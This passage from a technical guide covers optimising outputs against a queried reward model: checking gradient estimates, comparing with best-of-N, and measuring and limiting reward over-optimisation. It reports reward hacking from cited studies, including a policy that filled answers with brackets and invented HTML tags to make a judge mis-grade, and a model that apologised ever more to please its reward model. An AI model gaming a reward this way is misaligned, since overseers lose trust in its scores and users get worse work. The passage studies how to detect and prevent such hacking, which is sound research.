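r(x + μv) − r(x − μv) ≈ 2μ(ĝ·v).

We can test ĝ by drawing 100 new directions, querying the reward model on both sides of the point along each one, and comparing the score differences with those ĝ predicts. If the reward is linear and the scores are exact, the correlation between the measured and predicted differences estimates the cosine between ĝ and the true gradient. With 100 pairs and an expected correlation of 0.30, the standard error is about 0.09. Noise in the new scores divides the correlation by √(1 + ν), so we need to multiply the measured value by √(1 + ν) before comparing it with the split-half test.

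Random errors make ĝ too long, so the predictions will be far too large even if the estimate is sound. At d = 1000 and K = 100, the best-fitting line through the points should have a slope of about 0.09, the shrinkage factor from earlier. A slope much closer to zero, or a negative one, is a warning.

Another test needs fewer queries. It uses two along ĝ itself, one on each side of x at the usual distance μ√d. When K is much smaller than d, the difference between the two scores should be about √K times as large as along a random direction. With 30 directions, the ratio is about 5.5 however many weights the model has, so the test works even where the split-half test is uninformative. If the original scores were pure noise, the new difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Repeating the test at half the distance shows whether curvature has distorted the result.

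### Matching the query budget of best-of-N

Even with a sound gradient estimate, the method may do no better than best-of-N sampling with the same number of queries. A run with K = 16 antithetic pairs and 100 steps uses 3,200 queries, so it should be compared with best-of-3,200, plus one draw for every query spent on the pilot, the tests and tuning. The count should also include generator calls and backward passes if they take significant time. Without this matching, a lead as narrow as ZeNO's on one generator would be little evidence that the method is better.

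Two methods can produce the same number of outputs but use different amounts of computation. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) used exact reward gradients to steer language models that fill in masked text over many steps. On one benchmark, the best of four steered answers had an average reward of 3.91, compared with 2.99 for the best of four ordinary answers. An outside judge scored them 4.25 and 4.15 respectively. But steering also required gradient steps through the reward model at each stage of generation.

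Best-of-N should also be tested at smaller values of N, because a very large N can reduce quality. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) found that the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as computing time increased. With 1,024 answers per question and a reward model trained on general preferences, best-of-N averaged 53.5% over five benchmarks, while majority voting over the same number of answers, without a reward model, averaged 62.3%. A gradient method could therefore beat best-of-N at a matched budget only because best-of-N had over-optimised. Choosing N with an outside judge avoids this problem.

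### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are exactly zero | Rounded or clipped scores; perturbed text that comes out unchanged | Inspect the raw scores and outputs, then widen the radius |
| Estimates become extremely long | Noise or rounding divided by a small μ; a jump; a one-point estimator with no baseline | Repeat the same queries, then double μ |
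| The halves do not agree | Too few directions; noise; curvature | Compare with the expected agreement |
| The halves agree but the reward does not rise | Steps too long; shared bias; a reversed sign; clipping or rescaling that cancels the step | Try much shorter steps both ways along the estimate |
| Progress stops abruptly | A changed service; a scoring limit | Score the reference outputs again |
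| The reward rises but outputs do not improve | Lucky scores; a fault in the reward model | Score again, then ask an outside judge |

Coarse rounding inside a model can also lengthen the estimates. In a test on a small network, *GRZO* reports that rounding the weights to 4 bits increased the average length of MeZO's updates from 66.6 to 274.8. The length stayed at 13.4 for a method that divides the score differences by their standard deviation. This division keeps the steps steady but hides a sign of coarse rounding, so it helps to record the raw score differences as well.

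### A poor estimate or a poor reward model

Following a poor gradient estimate usually fails to raise the queried reward. If the estimate is good but the reward model is poor, the reward rises without the output improving. The same pattern can appear when the chosen output scored high by luck, so it needs to be scored again with fresh calls to the reward model.

| Queried reward | Outside judgment | Diagnosis |
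|---|---|---|
| Does not rise | Does not improve | Poor estimate, bad step size or no slope left |
| Rises, but falls back on rescoring | Does not improve | Selection of lucky scores |
| Rises and stays high on rescoring | Does not improve, or falls | Over-optimisation |
| Rises and stays high on rescoring | Improves | No failure so far |

If 100 equally good outputs each get one score with a noise standard deviation of 0.6, as with Yagubyan's judges, luck alone will put the highest score about 1.5 points above the true value. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a milder case. The optimiser chose a prompt using 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks, the prompt raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than in validation. The paper attributes the difference to selection from a small sample under a noisy judge. The new tasks used the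 same reward, so the result shows a real gain in that reward but does not show that people would prefer the reports.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The usual experiment follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A "gold" reward model is used in place of human labellers. It labels the pairs used to train a second reward model, the proxy, and later scores the outputs that an optimiser finds using the proxy. The main finding, as summarised in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that optimising against an imperfect proxy can eventually reduce the gold score, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-N.

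Such experiments often measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of outputs. For best-of-N it is

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 0.19 for N = 2 and 5.0 for N = 405. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this range to compare three reward models on 1,000 prompts. All three gave higher scores as N grew. The standard Bradley–Terry model gave the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated its choices lowest.

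Accuracy on a fixed test set can't replace this measurement. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before judging with ones that answer immediately. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually worse as training rewards, as judged by a learned gold model. Some partly trained reward models also gave better results than the finished versions.

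The damage can be severe when the proxy is a language-model judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school mathematics, using a judge of the same size that was given the correct answers. Without a safeguard, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run with a smaller model, the outputs filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that caused the judge to make grading errors. Training on a fixed rule instead of the judge raised the larger model's accuracy to 72.9%.

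Reward over-optimisation sometimes appears as a simple habit in a model's outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies, so the language model apologised more and more until training collapsed. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists excessive stylisation and deformed objects as two kinds of reward hacking in image generators.

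Held-out reward models take little enough compute to use throughout a run, but they may have the same faults as the one being optimised. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an earlier finding that optimisers still exploit a group of reward models when they all reward the same irrelevant feature. Agreement between several reward models is therefore better evidence if they were trained on different data with different methods. A rule that checks whether answers are correct is better still, where one exists.

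Human checks are often too small to be conclusive. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) tests with scorers other than its training reward, but its human comparison covers only 30 prompts, with one author as the sole judge. Even with an independent judge, a win rate from 30 comparisons has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 points, small enough to distinguish a win rate of 55% from an even split.

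People can also rate a sample before optimisation starts. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the gain in human ratings as

A√κ + Bκ,

where κ is the KL divergence. A is √2 times the covariance between human rating and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B measures whether the gain accelerates or levels off. In one test, they reweighted a set of summaries towards those that a GPT-4o judge scored highly, up to κ = 0.10. The average human rating rose by 0.068, and the forecasts missed by 0.012 on average.

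The forecast covers only gentle optimisation, since even best-of-2 sampling normally exceeds the tested range. In a check with actual training, the gain was 0.021, about half the 0.042 that ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. A separate reward model, not people, judged the results of that check.

### Do smoothed gradients exploit a reward model less?

Smoothing should protect against narrow false peaks. Suppose a reward model has a false peak in the shape of a Gaussian bump, with width w in m of its coordinates and no dependence on the others. Averaging over a Gaussian cloud of radius μ multiplies its height by

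(1 + μ²/w²)^(−m/2).

| Fault in the reward model | Share left after smoothing |
|---|---|
| Peak of width μ in one coordinate | 71% |
| Peak of width μ in 10 coordinates | 3% |
| Peak of width 10μ in 1,000 coordinates | 0.7% |
| Bonus that grows linearly with some feature | 100% |

The third peak nearly disappears, although it is much wider than μ, because in 1,000 dimensions most queries land about 32μ away. The last row shows the main objection to relying on smoothing. A length bonus that grows steadily along some direction gives every point in the cloud the same false slope, so averaging doesn't remove it. The same is true of the taste for strong colours in the earlier example. Smoothing also removes narrow peaks that reflect real preferences.

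Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, make the case for smoothing more precise. For a small radius, the smoothed reward is approximately

r(x) + (μ²/2) × (sum of the curvatures of r at x).

Curvature is negative at a peak, so smoothing lowers sharp peaks more than flat ones. On a test function, the estimator reduced the total curvature with μ = 0.1. As μ approached zero, it left the curvature almost unchanged, as exact gradients did. In that test, the preference for flat solutions came from the finite smoothing radius μ, not from the randomness of the estimates.

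Their convergence proof covers convex losses, where all minima have the same loss, but a reward model's false peak may be higher than the true one. With d = 1000 and μ = 0.01, the smoothing penalty is 0.05 times the average curvature per coordinate. A false peak 0.5 higher than a flat, true one would therefore stay higher after smoothing unless its average curvature exceeded 10.

Several experiments link sharpness with reward hacking. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, trained an image generator on one preference model and tracked its scores on two others. The sharpness of the training reward had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with those two scores. These correlations were measured over a training run, so something else could have changed both sharpness and quality. Ackermann and colleagues found that a language model's gradient norm rose as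 it began to exploit its judge. In another experiment, as the reward model's error fell, random changes to the weights reduced the reward by less.

Unlike Gaussian smoothing, the remedies in both papers use exact gradients. Kim and Sim move each image a fixed distance in the direction that lowers its score fastest, and perturb the generator's weights in a similar way. For a linear reward with gradient g, moving the image a distance ρ lowers the score by ρ‖g‖, so the method penalises steepness. Gaussian smoothing leaves the same reward unchanged. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the length of the policy gradient. In the mathematics task with the 1.5-billion-weight model, their penalty gave 67.8% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for the usual KL penalty. They also warn that their penalty could favour a flat but incorrect maximum. Neither paper's result shows that averaging over random directions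 would work as well.

Ono and colleagues apply the idea to the reward model's weights. They calculate how much its last layer would have to change before an answer moved from above the group's average score to below it, or the reverse. Answers that a small change would flip then count for less in training. In most settings, this method won the most comparisons judged by a gold model. However, it requires access to the last layer, and a strongly learned bias towards apologies could pass the test because a small change wouldn't reverse it.

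Noisy gradient estimates could also appear safer just because they slow optimisation. A run that raises the proxy score by one point usually leaves less opportunity for reward hacking than one that raises it by five. Tests of whether ES resists reward hacking should therefore compare outputs at the same proxy score as well as at the same query budget, to separate any protective effect from slower progress.

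None of these experiments isolates the effect of smoothing. A decisive one would use an open reward model and start four optimisers from the same outputs:

- one with exact gradients of r
- one with accurate gradients of r_μ, averaged over many points
- one with noisy estimates at a very small radius
- one with noisy estimates at the same radius as the second.

People would rate the outputs without knowing which optimiser produced them. If the second and fourth had better ratings than the first and third at equal proxy scores, the improvement would be due to smoothing. If the third also had better ratings than the first, noise would help too. If all four had the same ratings, the noisy methods would be slower without producing better outputs.

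The experiment should include one reward model with an artificial narrow peak and another with an artificial bonus for length. The calculation above predicts that smoothing will help with the first but not the second. Until there are results, users should treat smoothing as a possible protection against narrow faults and measure over-optimisation as carefully as they would with exact gradients.

### When to stop

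The first stopping rule ends the run when new score differences along the estimated gradient have been indistinguishable from noise for several steps and doubling K doesn't help. If the reference scores have changed, the run should pause until the pilot has been repeated.

The gradient may remain clear long after it has stopped being useful, so a second stopping rule is needed. Before the run, the experimenter chooses an outside judge, how often to consult it and how many outputs it will see. The experimenter stops the run after a fixed number of consultations without improvement and returns to the step that the judge rated highest, not the one with the highest proxy reward.

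A number of steps that is safe on one task may not be safe on another. Tejaswi and colleagues found that both the reward and the outside judge's score usually improved up to three or four gradient steps at each stage of writing. Beyond four steps, the judge's score collapsed, although on one benchmark the reward kept improving up to five. They used exact gradients, so these numbers don't apply to noisy estimates.

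A rising gradient norm is a reason to consult the judge early. When the reward model can only be queried, the pilot's formula for ‖g‖² can track the norm of the reward's gradient. However, the evidence from Ackermann and colleagues is about the policy's gradient, and a broad bias may not raise either norm.

For gentle training, the forecast from repeated ratings can set a limit on KL divergence in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest choosing the largest KL divergence in the tested range at which a cautious lower estimate of the human gain stays above the smallest gain worth having. They haven't checked how often the true gain falls below that estimate, so the limit still needs testing with new ratings.

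Choosing the best step with an outside judge also selects for that judge's errors. The final comparison should therefore be made by people, or at least by a judge that played no part in the run. It should compare the chosen outputs with both the starting outputs and the best-of-N outputs. If the optimised outputs don't win, the better of the other two should be used, however much the reward has risen.
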